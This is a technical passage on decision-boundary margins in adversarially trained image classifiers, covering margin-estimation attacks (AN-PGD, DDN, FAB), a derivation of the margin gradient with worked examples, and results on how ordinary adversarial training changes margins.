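Ding and colleagues use a simpler method in MMA training, Adaptive Norm PGD (AN-PGD). It first runs ordinary PGD with an initial budget and keeps only the direction of the resulting perturbation. It then finds the length by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval to locate the point where φ crosses zero. If PGD changed the label, the crossing lies between zero and the perturbation's length. If not, the method searches longer lengths, up to a set maximum.

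For φ(x) = 1 − x², with x = 0.5 and an initial budget of 0.7, PGD moves to 1.2 and changes the label. The bisection then tries lengths of 0.35, 0.525, 0.4375 and 0.48125, which converge to the true margin of 0.5. The flatness of φ near the start made the first-order estimate inaccurate, but it doesn't affect this method, which evaluates φ itself along the line.

For images with thousands of pixels, the remaining error in the estimated distance comes from the search direction. PGD searches for the perturbation with the highest loss at the initial budget, and the direction of that perturbation may not lead to the nearest boundary point. If the boundary is flat and the direction is off by an angle θ, the measured ℓ2 distance is R/cos θ, where R is the true distance. The estimate is 6% too large when θ is 20 degrees and 41% too large when θ is 45 degrees.

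For ℓ2 margins, researchers often use the Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) attack, which Ding and colleagues name as an alternative to AN-PGD. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues describe it in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018). Each step moves the perturbation along the loss gradient and then rescales it to a chosen length. That length shrinks by a small fraction γ if the current point is adversarial and grows by γ if it isn't. Near the boundary, shrinking and growing steps alternate, and each pair multiplies the length by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², so the search becomes finer. With γ = 0.05, each pair shortens the perturbation by 0.25%.

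Earlier ℓ2 attacks minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a misclassification term, and had to search for the right weight for each image. On MNIST, the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵. DDN needs no such weight. Rony and colleagues used it to get comparable distances in about 100 steps, instead of the thousands that the leading attack of the time often needed. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took under 10 minutes instead of more than 35 hours.

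### The soft boundary

FAB is slow when there are many classes. Any other class might have the nearest boundary, so each step needs the gradient of every logit, which takes K backward passes for K classes. On CIFAR-10, 20 steps take about 200 backward passes per image, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes they would take 20,000. The version of FAB in AutoAttack avoids this by considering one other class at a time. Croce and Hein explain that its running time then depends on the number of classes tried, which they fix at nine. That is acceptable for testing but still slow for training, which needs new boundary points for every batch.

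Xu and colleagues instead merge all the rivals into one smooth function. They replace the maximum in φ with a log-sum-exp, where β > 0 is a setting called the temperature:

φ(x) = z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j

Φ(x; β) = z_y − (1/β) log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(β z_j)

Here z_j is the logit of class j and y is the true class. The soft boundary is the set where Φ is zero, and the soft margin is the distance from x to it. Φ has a single gradient, so each step of FAB needs one backward pass, however many classes there are. Ding and colleagues use the same function with β = 1, partly because the gradient of φ changes abruptly whenever a different wrong class has the largest logit, which made training unstable.

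The two functions are never far apart. The sum has K − 1 terms, so it is at least as large as its largest term and at most K − 1 times as large. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

φ(x) − log(K−1)/β ≤ Φ(x; β) ≤ φ(x)

On the soft boundary Φ is zero, so φ lies between 0 and log(K−1)/β. With ten classes, this gap is at most 2.20 for β = 1 and 0.44 for Xu and colleagues' choice of β = 5, and it shrinks to zero as β grows. For a given β, it is largest when the other classes' logits are all equal and nearly zero when one is much larger than the rest. The gap is measured in logits, so the corresponding distance in pixel values depends on how steep φ is near the boundary.

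The right-hand inequality makes the soft margin a lower bound on the true margin R, so increasing the soft margin raises the minimum value R can take. If an input x has Φ > 0 and x̂ is its nearest point on the true boundary, then φ is zero at x̂, so Φ is zero or negative there. Φ must therefore pass through zero somewhere on the line from x to x̂, and that point of the soft boundary is no farther from x than x̂ is. Some correctly classified inputs have no soft margin. For example, if the true class has a logit of 4 and two other classes have logits of 3.9, φ is 0.1, but at β = 5 Φ is about −0.04.

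This guarantee applies to the exact soft margin, which is as hard to compute as R. The distance FAB finds to the soft boundary is an upper bound on the soft margin, so it may be larger or smaller than R. In training, Xu and colleagues use 20 steps and discard points that fail two basic checks, which about 95% of the points pass. They drop the zero-gradient condition because meeting it would take far too many steps. The points they train on are therefore close to the soft boundary but not necessarily the nearest points on it.

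## How does the margin change when the network's weights change?

Training adjusts weights by following a gradient, so enlarging margins directly requires the gradient of R with respect to the weights θ. For a linear classifier, R has a formula that is easy to differentiate, but for a deep network, R comes from a search for the nearest boundary point x̂, and it isn't obvious how to differentiate the result.

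Adversarial training also involves a search, but an easier one, because the ball of radius ε that PGD searches stays the same when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a standard result about maxima over a fixed set, therefore lets the method hold the worst perturbation fixed and differentiate only the loss. The search for x̂, however, runs over the decision boundary, which moves with the weights. Ding and colleagues identify this as the technical difficulty in maximising margins. The margin's gradient with respect to the weights still has a short formula, which depends only on how φ behaves at x̂.

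### Deriving the margin gradient

The logit margin φ(x, θ) depends on both the input x and the weights θ. If the weights change smoothly during training, at a rate θ′, the nearest boundary point to x, x̂, moves with velocity x̂′ while x stays fixed. The derivation in the ℓ2 norm has three steps.

1. The point x̂ stays on the boundary, so φ(x̂, θ) is always zero and its rate of change is zero too. By the chain rule,

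   ∇ₓφ(x̂)·x̂′ + ∇θφ(x̂)·θ′ = 0

The first term is the change in φ due to the movement of x̂, and the second is the change due to the new weights.

2. Let u be the unit vector pointing from x to x̂. The distance R = ‖x̂ − x‖ changes at the rate

   R′ = u·x̂′

   Only movement along u counts. If x̂ slides sideways along the boundary, the distance doesn't change to first order.

3. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so u is parallel to the input gradient at x̂. That gradient points towards higher φ, which means back towards x, where φ is positive. Hence

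   u = −∇ₓφ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖₂

Putting the third equation into the second and then using the first gives

R′ = −∇ₓφ(x̂)·x̂′ / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖₂ = ∇θφ(x̂)·θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖₂

The unknown velocity x̂′ has dropped out. Since the equation holds for every possible θ′, the margin gradient is

∇θR = ∇θφ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖_q

with q = 2 here and, in general, the dual of the norm that measures R.

The numerator determines whether the boundary moves away from x or toward it. If a change in the weights raises φ at the old x̂, that point is now on the correct side, so the boundary has moved away from x. If the change lowers φ there, the boundary has moved closer. The denominator converts the change in logits into a distance. Where φ is steep, a small step in the input cancels the gain, so the boundary moves only a little. For example, a gain of 0.1 in φ moves the boundary by 0.02 where the slope is 5, and by 0.002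 where the slope is 50.

For a single image, the denominator affects only the length of the gradient. When training averages over a batch, it also affects how much each image counts. Leaving it out overweights images whose boundary lies on a steep part of φ, relative to the true gradient of the average margin.

### The linear example

For φ(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with weights 3 and 4 and b = −5, the input (3, 4) has R = 4 and x̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The derivative of φ with respect to (w₁, w₂, b) is (x₁, x₂, 1), which at x̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 1). The slope of φ is 5, so

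∇R = (0.6, 0.8, 1) / 5 = (0.12, 0.16, 0.2)

Here one can check the result by differentiating R = φ(x)/‖w‖ directly:

- ∂R/∂w₁ = x₁/‖w‖ − φ(x)·w₁/‖w‖³ = 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12
- ∂R/∂w₂ = x₂/‖w‖ − φ(x)·w₂/‖w‖³ = 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16
- ∂R/∂b = 1/‖w‖ = 0.2

Adding the gradient to the parameters changes the weights to 3.12 and 4.16 and the bias b to −4.8. The margin rises from 4 to 4.077, close to the 4.08 estimated from the gradient.

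Scaling all the parameters does not change R. Scaling up moves them in the direction (3, 4, −5), and the dot product of the margin gradient with that direction is 0.36 + 0.64 − 1 = 0. The gradient of φ at the clean input is (3, 4, 1), and its dot product with the same direction is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Training on the logit margin therefore favors scaling the parameters up.

A change that increases φ at the clean input can reduce the margin R. Raising the weights by a tenth, to 3.3 and 4.4, and lowering b to −6 increases φ at the clean input from 20 to 21.5, but the margin falls from 4 to 3.91. The margin gradient predicts this fall (0.036 + 0.064 − 0.2 = −0.1) because it is based on the change in φ at (0.6, 0.8), where the lower b outweighs the larger weights.

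The scaling result carries over to the networks that Lyu and Li studied, in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies φ by c^L. Differentiating this relation at c = 1 gives

θ·∇θφ(x, θ) = L·φ(x, θ)

at any input where the derivative exists. The right-hand side is positive at a correctly classified image and zero at x̂, so the margin gradient is always at a right angle to the weight vector. Networks with bias terms in every layer generally lack this property, but the same argument works for their last layer alone, since scaling its weights and biases scales every logit.

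### A missing minus sign

Ding and colleagues published a formula for the margin gradient in 2018, and Xu and colleagues published theirs in 2023. The two should agree, but as printed they have opposite signs. Ding and colleagues work with the loss L = −φ and with the perturbation δ = x̂ − x. In that notation, their result is

∇θR = C·∂L/∂θ, where C = ⟨∂‖δ‖/∂δ, ∂L/∂δ⟩ / ‖∂L/∂δ‖₂²

The loss rises along the shortest successful perturbation, so C is positive. The formula would then mean that raising the loss at x̂ enlarges the margin, which is backwards. In the linear example, the formula gives (−0.12, −0.16, −0.2). In its remark on the formula, the paper correctly recommends gradient descent on the loss to raise the margin.

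Their proof shows where the sign belongs. The margin is the smallest ‖δ‖ for which L = 0, and the Lagrangian of this problem is ‖δ‖ + λL. At the minimum its derivative with respect to δ vanishes:

∂‖δ‖/∂δ + λ·∂L/∂δ = 0

Taking the inner product of both sides with ∂L/∂δ gives λ = −C. The envelope theorem, a general result about how an optimum responds to a parameter, then says that the gradient of the smallest ‖δ‖ is the derivative of the Lagrangian with δ and λ held fixed. That derivative is λ·∂L/∂θ, so

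∇θR = −C·∂L/∂θ = C·∇θφ(x̂)

For a smooth norm, C equals 1/‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖_q, and the corrected formula matches that of Xu and colleagues. The error is harmless in practice, because following the advice to descend the loss still moves the weights in the right direction.

A third derivation, by Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, supports the correction. It covers how any point on a network's decision boundary moves when the weights change, not only the point nearest to an image. Requiring the point to stay on the boundary doesn't determine its velocity, because the point could also slide along the boundary. They choose the smallest velocity that meets this requirement, which is perpendicular to the boundary. They report that their gradient of the distance to the nearest point matches that of Ding and colleagues "up to a sign difference".

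Atzmon and colleagues also turned the result into a convenient piece of software. Storing the velocity of a boundary point with respect to every weight would take at least as many numbers as the network has weights, for each point. Instead they write the point as a function of the weights,

p(θ) = x̂ − [∇ₓφ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖₂²] · φ(x̂, θ)

and freeze everything on the right except the θ inside the last φ. This takes only as many stored numbers as the image has pixel values. A training program can put p(θ) into any loss, such as one based on the distance from x to p(θ), and automatic differentiation then produces the right gradient.

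In the linear example, raising w₁ from 3 to 3.1 moves p to (0.593, 0.790), while the true nearest boundary point moves to (0.543, 0.829). The positions differ noticeably because the true point also slides along the boundary. Their distances from the input are 4.012 and 4.011, so ignoring the slide changes the distance by only about 0.001.

### Other norms

The derivation changes slightly for a smooth ℓp norm other than ℓ2, with the gradient of the norm replacing u. This gradient still points opposite to ∇ₓφ(x̂), but its ℓq norm is 1, so the dual norm appears in the denominator.

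The ℓ∞ norm is harder because it isn't smooth. It equals the largest change to any pixel value, and at x̂ many pixel values typically share the largest change, so the norm has no gradient there. Xu and colleagues prove that the formula still holds under suitable conditions. The idea is to follow the individual pixel values instead of differentiating the norm. If φ at x̂ depends on a given pixel value, that value must have changed by the full distance R, in the direction that lowers φ. As long as x̂ moves continuously and the gradient varies continuously, this remains true during a small change in the weights. So when R grows at the rate R′, every such pixel value moves outwards at exactly that rate. The resulting fall in φ is R′ times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Since φ must stay at zero,

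R′·‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖₁ = ∇θφ(x̂)·θ′

In the linear example, each norm has its own nearest boundary point and so its own margin gradient:

| Norm | x̂ | Dual norm of (3, 4) | ∇R for (w₁, w₂, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (0.12, 0.16, 0.2) |
| ℓ∞ | (1/7, 8/7) | 7 | (0.020, 0.163, 0.143) |
| ℓ1 | (3, −1) | 4 | (0.75, −0.25, 0.25) |

All three rows match direct differentiation. Raising w₂ reduces the ℓ1 margin, even though it increases the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins and the logit margin. A weight change can also move the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins in opposite directions. Changing the weights from (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.95) raises the ℓ2 margin from 4 to 4.003 but lowers the ℓ∞ margin from 2.857 to 2.851. Training to increase the margin in one norm therefore doesn't necessarily increase it in another.

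Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If some pixels of x̂ are at either limit, the shortest allowed path might not meet the boundary at a right angle, and the denominator in the margin gradient changes. The gradient still has the same direction as ∇θφ(x̂), as long as the other pixel values are free to move.

### When the formula holds

Ding and colleagues prove their smooth version assuming that the nearest boundary point is unique and that the norm and the loss are twice continuously differentiable around it. They also assume that a matrix built from the gradient of the loss and the second derivatives of the norm and the loss has full rank. Among other things, the rank condition excludes a boundary that curves around x in some direction just as a sphere of radius R would. With such a boundary, a tiny change in the weights could move x̂ far along it.

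Uniqueness matters because when two boundary points are equally near, R becomes the distance to whichever is closer after the weights change. For example, with one input, one parameter and φ(x) = 1 − (x − a)², the boundary points are a − 1 and a + 1, and the margin at x = 0 is 1 − |a|. At a = 0 both points are at distance 1. The formula gives a gradient of +1 at the right-hand point and −1 at the left-hand one, but R falls whichever way a moves. In general, when several points tie, R changes at the lowest of their individual rates. A training method that uses the gradient at only one of them may push that part of the boundary away from the input and pull another part closer.

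Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem when steps have finite size. With a = 0.1, the nearest point is −0.9, and the gradient correctly points towards a smaller a. But a step of 0.3 overshoots to a = −0.2, and the margin drops from 0.9 to 0.8. Ding and colleagues therefore promise an increase only "with a proper step size".

Ordinary networks also break the smoothness condition, because the output of a ReLU network has folds where units switch on or off. If x̂ lies inside a region where the network is linear, the fold is out of reach of small changes and the formula holds. But x̂ can also sit exactly on a fold. An example with two inputs and two parameters is

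φ(x) = max(x₁ + a, x₂ + b)

which one ReLU unit can express. With a = b = 0, the misclassified region is the quadrant where both inputs are at most zero. For the input (1, 1), its nearest point is the corner (0, 0), at distance √2. The true gradient of R with respect to (a, b) is (0.71, 0.71). Just off the fold, the formula gives (1, 0) on one side and (0, 1) on the other. Both are wrong, though a small step along either still increases R.

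For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues state a weaker result, which also requires a unique nearest point. It says that some direction in weight space both reduces the loss at x̂ and increases the margin. Other directions that reduce the loss can decrease the margin. In the corner example, setting a = 0.1 and b = −0.3 raises φ at (0, 0) from 0 to 0.1, but the margin falls from 1.41 to 1.30 because the quadrant moves closer in the second coordinate by more than it moves away in the first.

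The more serious problem in practice is that an attack may find a boundary point that is only locally nearest. The formula still gives the correct rate of change of the distance to that point, because the derivation doesn't depend on distant parts of the boundary. But that distance is only an upper bound on R, so increasing it may not increase R. For example, let φ(x) = 1 − (x − a)² with a = 0.1, and suppose an attack on x = 0 finds the boundary point 1.1. The distance to this point has gradient +1 with respect to a. Raising a to 0.2 moves the point out to 1.2 but reduces the true margin from 0.9 to 0.8.

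If the search stops at a boundary point p that isn't even locally nearest, the path from x meets the boundary at some other angle. Suppose it is off from the perpendicular by an angle α, and the method keeps the direction of search fixed, as the bisection in AN-PGD does. The distance to the boundary along that line then has the ℓ2 gradient

∇θφ(p) / (‖∇ₓφ(p)‖₂ · cos α)

The direction in weight space is still that of ∇θφ at the point found, and for moderate angles the cosine changes the length only slightly. An imperfect search therefore does more harm by evaluating ∇θφ at the wrong point than by getting the length wrong.

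The nearest boundary point can also jump as the weights change. For example, suppose φ(x) = (2 − x)·((x − 1)² + c) and the input is x = 0. When c is positive, the only boundary point is x = 2. The derivative of φ with respect to c is 2 − x, which is zero at x = 2, so the margin gradient is zero.

Because φ is linear in c, changing c by any amount leaves the boundary point at 2 where it is. But when c falls from 0.01 to −0.01, φ dips below zero around x = 1, a new boundary point appears at 0.9, and R drops from 2 to 0.9. This drop could not have been predicted from any gradient computed at the old boundary point. A training method can only respond by searching again after each update, and a weak search may miss the new point.

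### Boundary speed

The same formula measures what any training method does to margins, including methods that never compute R. Xu and colleagues define the boundary speed of an input as the rate at which its margin changes during training:

s(x, t) = dR/dt = ∇θφ(x̂)·θ′(t) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖_q

Here θ′(t) is the rate at which the method changes the weights at time t. For gradient descent with very small steps, it is minus the gradient of the training loss. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the input, and a negative speed means it is moving closer. Each input has its own speed, so one update can make some images harder to attack and others easier.

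The training loss is an average over images, and so is its gradient. The boundary speed of one image is therefore a sum of contributions from all the images in the batch, including its own. The two-unit network of Smorodinsky and colleagues is small enough to show them separately. Its output is the first unit minus the second,

[w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊

where [·]₊ is the ReLU function, and its training points are +1 and −1, labelled by their signs. Take w₁ = 5.5, b₁ = 3, w₂ = −4.5 and b₂ = 4. The boundary is at 0.1, so the point +1 has a margin of 0.9 and the point −1 has a margin of 1.1. Both units are active at the boundary, where the output has a slope of 10. For the point +1, the margin gradient with respect to (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) is

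(0.1, 1, −0.1, −1) / 10 = (0.01, 0.1, −0.01, −0.1)

Smorodinsky and colleagues train with the exponential loss, the average of e^(−φ) over the training points. Each point now activates only one unit and has φ = 8.5. In one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the point +1 adds an amount A = ½η·e^(−8.5) to w₁ and b₁. The point −1 subtracts A from w₂ and adds A to b₂. The changes from +1 raise the margin of +1 by 0.11A and those from −1 lower it by 0.09A, for a net gain of 0.02A, or about two millionths of η.

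The gain is tiny because the two points push the boundary in opposite directions and nearly cancel, and because the loss is already close to zero, which makes A small. Once φ reaches 17 at both points, A will be about 5,000 times smaller. This mechanism causes the very slow convergence that Smorodinsky and colleagues proved. A step of the same length along the margin gradient of +1 would raise its margin about 14 times as much, but would reduce the margin of −1, which has margin to spare. The margin gradient also doesn't shrink with the loss, because it contains no loss term.

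An update's effect can also be measured by trying the update. *ExGrad* (2026) does this to improve adversarial training, using the logit margin at attacked inputs, which is measured at the network's output. For each batch, it computes three gradients: one from the clean inputs, one from the attacked inputs, and one from the attacked inputs after perturbing the weights. It takes a trial step along each, records how the margin changes, restores the weights, and combines the three gradients into a single update. It tests the steps because a step can lower the loss it was computed from but barely raise the margin of some adversarial examples, or even reduce it.

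Trial steps capture the effect of a finite update, which a derivative only approximates, but applying them to R would require a new search for x̂ after every trial. The margin gradient needs one search per image, followed by two backward passes for the batch, one for the slopes and one for the weighted sum of the gradients of φ. Finding x̂ therefore accounts for nearly all the computation and most of the error.

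## Does ordinary adversarial training enlarge the margin?

Ordinary adversarial training uses PGD to search for the point with the highest loss within a fixed budget ε, rather than the nearest boundary point, and then updates the model to lower the loss there. This greatly enlarges margins on average, but it enlarges them less for the images closest to the boundary, and a single update moves the boundary towards some of those images.

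Paiton and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They estimated how accuracy falls as the perturbation gets longer:

| ℓ2 length of perturbation | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
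| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |

Among the images that each network classified correctly, the median margin is therefore between 0.1 and 0.25 with standard training and between 0.5 and 1 with adversarial training. The estimates come from attacks on only 100 images, and the true margins may be smaller, but the difference is far too large to be an accident of the sample. (The paper's abstract seems to report that distances shrink after adversarial training. Its data show that they grow.)

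Adversarial training also flattens the boundary. Paiton and colleagues found this both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. They used networks with a smooth activation function because calculating curvature requires second derivatives. The flattening was stronger in the directions that attacks find than in random ones. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did.

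### Comparing the budget with the margin

Ding and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the gains are uneven. It considers one image and one update, with −φ as the loss. Let m be the lowest value of φ that the attacker can reach within the budget ε, and suppose the update raises this lowest value. Before the update, some point within ε of the image had φ = m. Afterwards, no point within ε has a φ that low. The distance from the image to the nearest point where φ is m or less has therefore grown. Call this distance D(m). The margin R is D(0), so the effect on the margin depends on the sign of m:

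- If ε equals R, then m is zero and D(m) is the margin itself. The update enlarges the margin.
- If ε is smaller than R, then m is positive. An attacker reaches φ = m before reaching the boundary, so D(m) is a lower bound on the margin, and the update raises that lower bound.
- If ε is larger than R, then m is negative and lies beyond the boundary. D(m) is an upper bound on the margin. The update raises the upper bound, and the margin itself can go either way.

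A one-dimensional example shows how the margin can shrink when the budget is too large. Suppose the image is at 0, the attacker can only move to the right, and φ falls steadily with the distance δ, as φ = 1 − δ. The margin is 1. With a budget of 3, PGD goes to δ = 3, where φ is −2. Two different updates could each raise φ there to −1.5:

| | φ at δ = 3 | D(−2) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −2 | 3 | 1 |
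| φ = 1.5 − δ | −1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| φ falls from 1 by 2 per unit until δ = 1, then by 0.25 per unit | −1.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Both updates reduce the loss at δ = 3 by the same amount, but one increases the margin by half and the other halves it. The update that halves the margin even raises the upper bound more. Adversarial training uses only the loss at δ = 3, so it does not favor either update.

A budget below the margin doesn't guarantee a larger margin either. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker gets φ down to 0.5. An update could raise φ at that point to 0.6 but make it fall by 3 per unit of distance beyond it, which moves the boundary from 1 to 0.7. The theorem guarantees only that the margin stays above 0.5. This is a smaller problem, since the image remains safe at the budget used in training. Images with R below ε most need a larger margin, and the theorem guarantees nothing for them.

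### Budgets that are too large

Margins are close to zero early in training, so a large fixed budget exceeds nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues reasoned that a budget that starts at zero and grows during training should work better, because it can stay below more of the margins as they grow. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with three ℓ∞ budgets, each either fixed from the start or growing linearly over 50 epochs. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attacks on it failed.

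| Training budget | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | fixed | 85.14% | 46.47% | 1.56% |
| 8/255 | growing | 85.63% | 46.19% | 1.48% |
| 16/255 | fixed | 68.86% | 46.09% | 7.01% |
| 16/255 | growing | 70.68% | 47.00% | 6.54% |
| 24/255 | fixed | 10.90% | 10.34% | 9.69% |
| 24/255 | growing | 58.36% | 41.13% | 9.66% |

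Training with a fixed budget of 24/255 failed: the network was hardly better than guessing. Its accuracy barely fell under attack, presumably because it gave almost every image the same answer. Increasing the budget during training prevented this failure at 24/255 but made little difference at 8/255 or 16/255. Even then, the network trained at 24/255 withstood attacks of that size on fewer than one test image in ten, so training at a given budget falls far short of giving most images a margin that large.

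The failure fits the theorem, but it may have a simpler cause. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability for every image has a cross-entropy of ln 10, about 2.30, whatever the attacker does. If the attacker's budget is so large that the network can't yet achieve a lower worst-case loss, it can do no better than ignore the image.

Ding and colleagues also tracked individual margins during training, this time in ℓ2. They trained one network adversarially with a budget of 2.5 and another with MMA, their method for enlarging margins directly. After every epoch, they measured margins by running 1,000 steps of DDN on 500 random training images. The average margin rose in both networks, but under adversarial training some images stayed close to the boundary throughout, while others ended with margins well above 2.5. At the end, 37.8% of the sampled images had margins below 0.05 under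 adversarial training, compared with 20.4% under MMA.

These shares include misclassified images, which Ding and colleagues count as having a margin of zero. The budget was also five times the customary 0.5. Paiton and colleagues tested a network trained with a budget of 0.5, and about 14% of test images were either misclassified or had margins below 0.1. The neglected group therefore seems to be much smaller at ordinary budgets, though the two experiments used different networks and images.

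### Updates that move the boundary both ways

Xu and colleagues gave two partly trained networks one update of adversarial training each, on a batch of images at the usual budget of 8/255. One network had standard training, with 85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The other had adversarial training, with 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. They calculated the boundary speed, the rate at which the margin changes, for every correctly classified image in the batch.

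In the first network, the boundary was moving towards 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255, and in the second, towards 29.4%. The update was training on these images, so it was making them easier to attack even though it was meant to protect them.

All of these images had margins below the budget, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of margin. Some may also have lost margin because their own worst-case loss rose. The theorem assumes that this loss falls, but an update reduces the average loss over the batch and can raise the loss on some images. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. It also covers only one update per network, and an image that loses margin in one update may regain it in the next. About 70% of the vulnerable images were not losing margin.

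### The highest cross-entropy may not be an error

The theorem uses −φ as the loss, but adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy. The two are related through the soft logit margin Φ, which merges all the rival classes into one smooth function. With the temperature β set to 1,

cross-entropy = ln(1 + e^(−Φ))

Raising the cross-entropy is therefore the same as lowering Φ. Ding and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training approximately maximises a lower bound on the margin when the budget is no larger than the soft margin, which can be much smaller than the true margin. If the budget exceeds the soft margin, the attacker may minimise the wrong quantity.

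Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy can leave the classification correct even when an adversarial example exists within the budget. Their linear classifier has two inputs and three classes, with logits

z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₁

The input (0, −1) belongs to class 1. Its logits are (1, 0, 0), so φ is 1. φ falls by √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance towards either of the other classes, so the boundary is 0.71 away. A budget of 0.8 is enough to cause an error, but the attacker has to move the input diagonally, towards class 2 or class 3.

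| Perturbation of length 0.8 | New logits | φ | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8), the highest cross-entropy | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| (0.57, 0.57), the lowest φ | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | −0.13 | 0.92 |

Cross-entropy rises most when the true class's score falls relative to both rivals' scores together, but an error requires only one rival to score higher than the true class. A perfect search for the highest cross-entropy therefore returns a correctly classified point, as it does for every budget between 0.71 and 1. The soft margin here is only 0.31, so the budget is well outside the range that Ding and colleagues' argument covers.

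The mismatch can be larger with more classes. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.11 and no rival above 0.10. The answer is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51, which is an error with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

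Minimising cross-entropy is still a sound way to train the network. When the network misclassifies an input, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the cross-entropy stays below ln 2 everywhere within the perturbation budget, there are no adversarial examples there. Robey and colleagues therefore keep cross-entropy for the weight updates and change only the attack. Their attack, BETA, searches separately for each wrong class, maximising the difference between that class's logit and the true class's, and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference.

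*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that BETA, with 30 steps and a single restart, matched AutoAttack as a test of finished networks and was about five times faster on average. In training, BETA prevented the late decline in test robustness that often affects adversarial training, but its extra searches required considerably more computation. The resulting robust accuracy was only comparable to that of standard methods, so correcting the mismatch doesn't produce much larger margins on CIFAR-10.

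It could still matter for particular images, but only where several rival classes have similar logits. Adversarial training may make that more common. Paiton and colleagues looked at which classes lie across the boundary in the 50 nearest perpendicular directions they found. Adversarial training made the mix of these classes more even for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### Linear classifiers

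Stronger results exist for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary through the origin can separate. In ℓ2, the attacker can lower φ by exactly ε‖w‖, so the lowest value within the budget is

φ(x) − ε‖w‖ = ‖w‖ · (R − ε)

Scaling up the weights lowers the ordinary loss on every correctly classified input without moving the boundary. In adversarial training, it lowers the worst-case loss only for inputs with margins above ε. For inputs with smaller margins, it raises that loss, and the boundary has to move away from them to reduce it.

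Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, use this to bound the training time. Their simplest case is the perceptron, an old algorithm that corrects the weights only after a mistake. In the adversarial version, a mistake is any input with R ≤ ε, and the correction adds yx − εw/‖w‖ to w. Let γ be the largest margin that a boundary can give to all the training inputs at once, and suppose that ε is below γ and no input is longer than 1. Each correction then moves w by at least γ − ε in the best direction, while ‖w‖² grows by at most (1 + ε)². After T corrections,

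T(γ − ε) ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √T · (1 + ε)

so T is at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))². With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the algorithm stops after at most 196 corrections, and every training input then has a margin of at least 0.4.

They prove a similar result for logistic regression, where the number of steps needed for a margin of ε grows only as a power of 1/(γ − ε). Standard gradient descent can be far slower. For a single input at (1, 0) with label +1 and a poor starting point, w = (0, 10), standard updates only add multiples of the input, so the second weight stays at 10 while the first grows roughly as ln t. Reaching a margin of 0.9 then takes about 900 million steps of size 1. Adversarial training with ε = 0.9 reaches it in 13 steps because the extra term shrinks the second weight.

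The gradient updates are essential to this speed. Charles and colleagues also considered a version that, in each round, picks any boundary that separates the classes on all the original and adversarial inputs so far. In the worst case, its margin can stay small for a number of rounds exponential in the number of dimensions.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget below the maximum margin γ converges to the SVM's boundary, just as standard training does. If the budget is close enough to γ for the planned number of steps T, the error in the boundary's direction shrinks roughly as 1/√T instead of 1/ln T, but in practice nobody knows γ in advance.

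With an ℓ∞ budget, training converges to the boundary with the largest ℓ2 margin after the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of every input. Li and colleagues proved only a logarithmic convergence rate for this case, and *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023) gives faster rates. All these results concern the smallest margin in the training set, not the average margin.

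When the budget ε exceeds γ, no boundary can give every input a margin of ε. Li and colleagues show that adversarial training is then equivalent to standard training with a penalty on the size of the weights. In ℓ2, once ε exceeds the length of the average yᵢxᵢ, this penalty is large enough that the worst-case loss is lowest at w = 0, where the classifier gives every input the same score. The network trained at a fixed 24/255 appears to do much the same.

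## How do methods that follow the margin gradient work, and how well?

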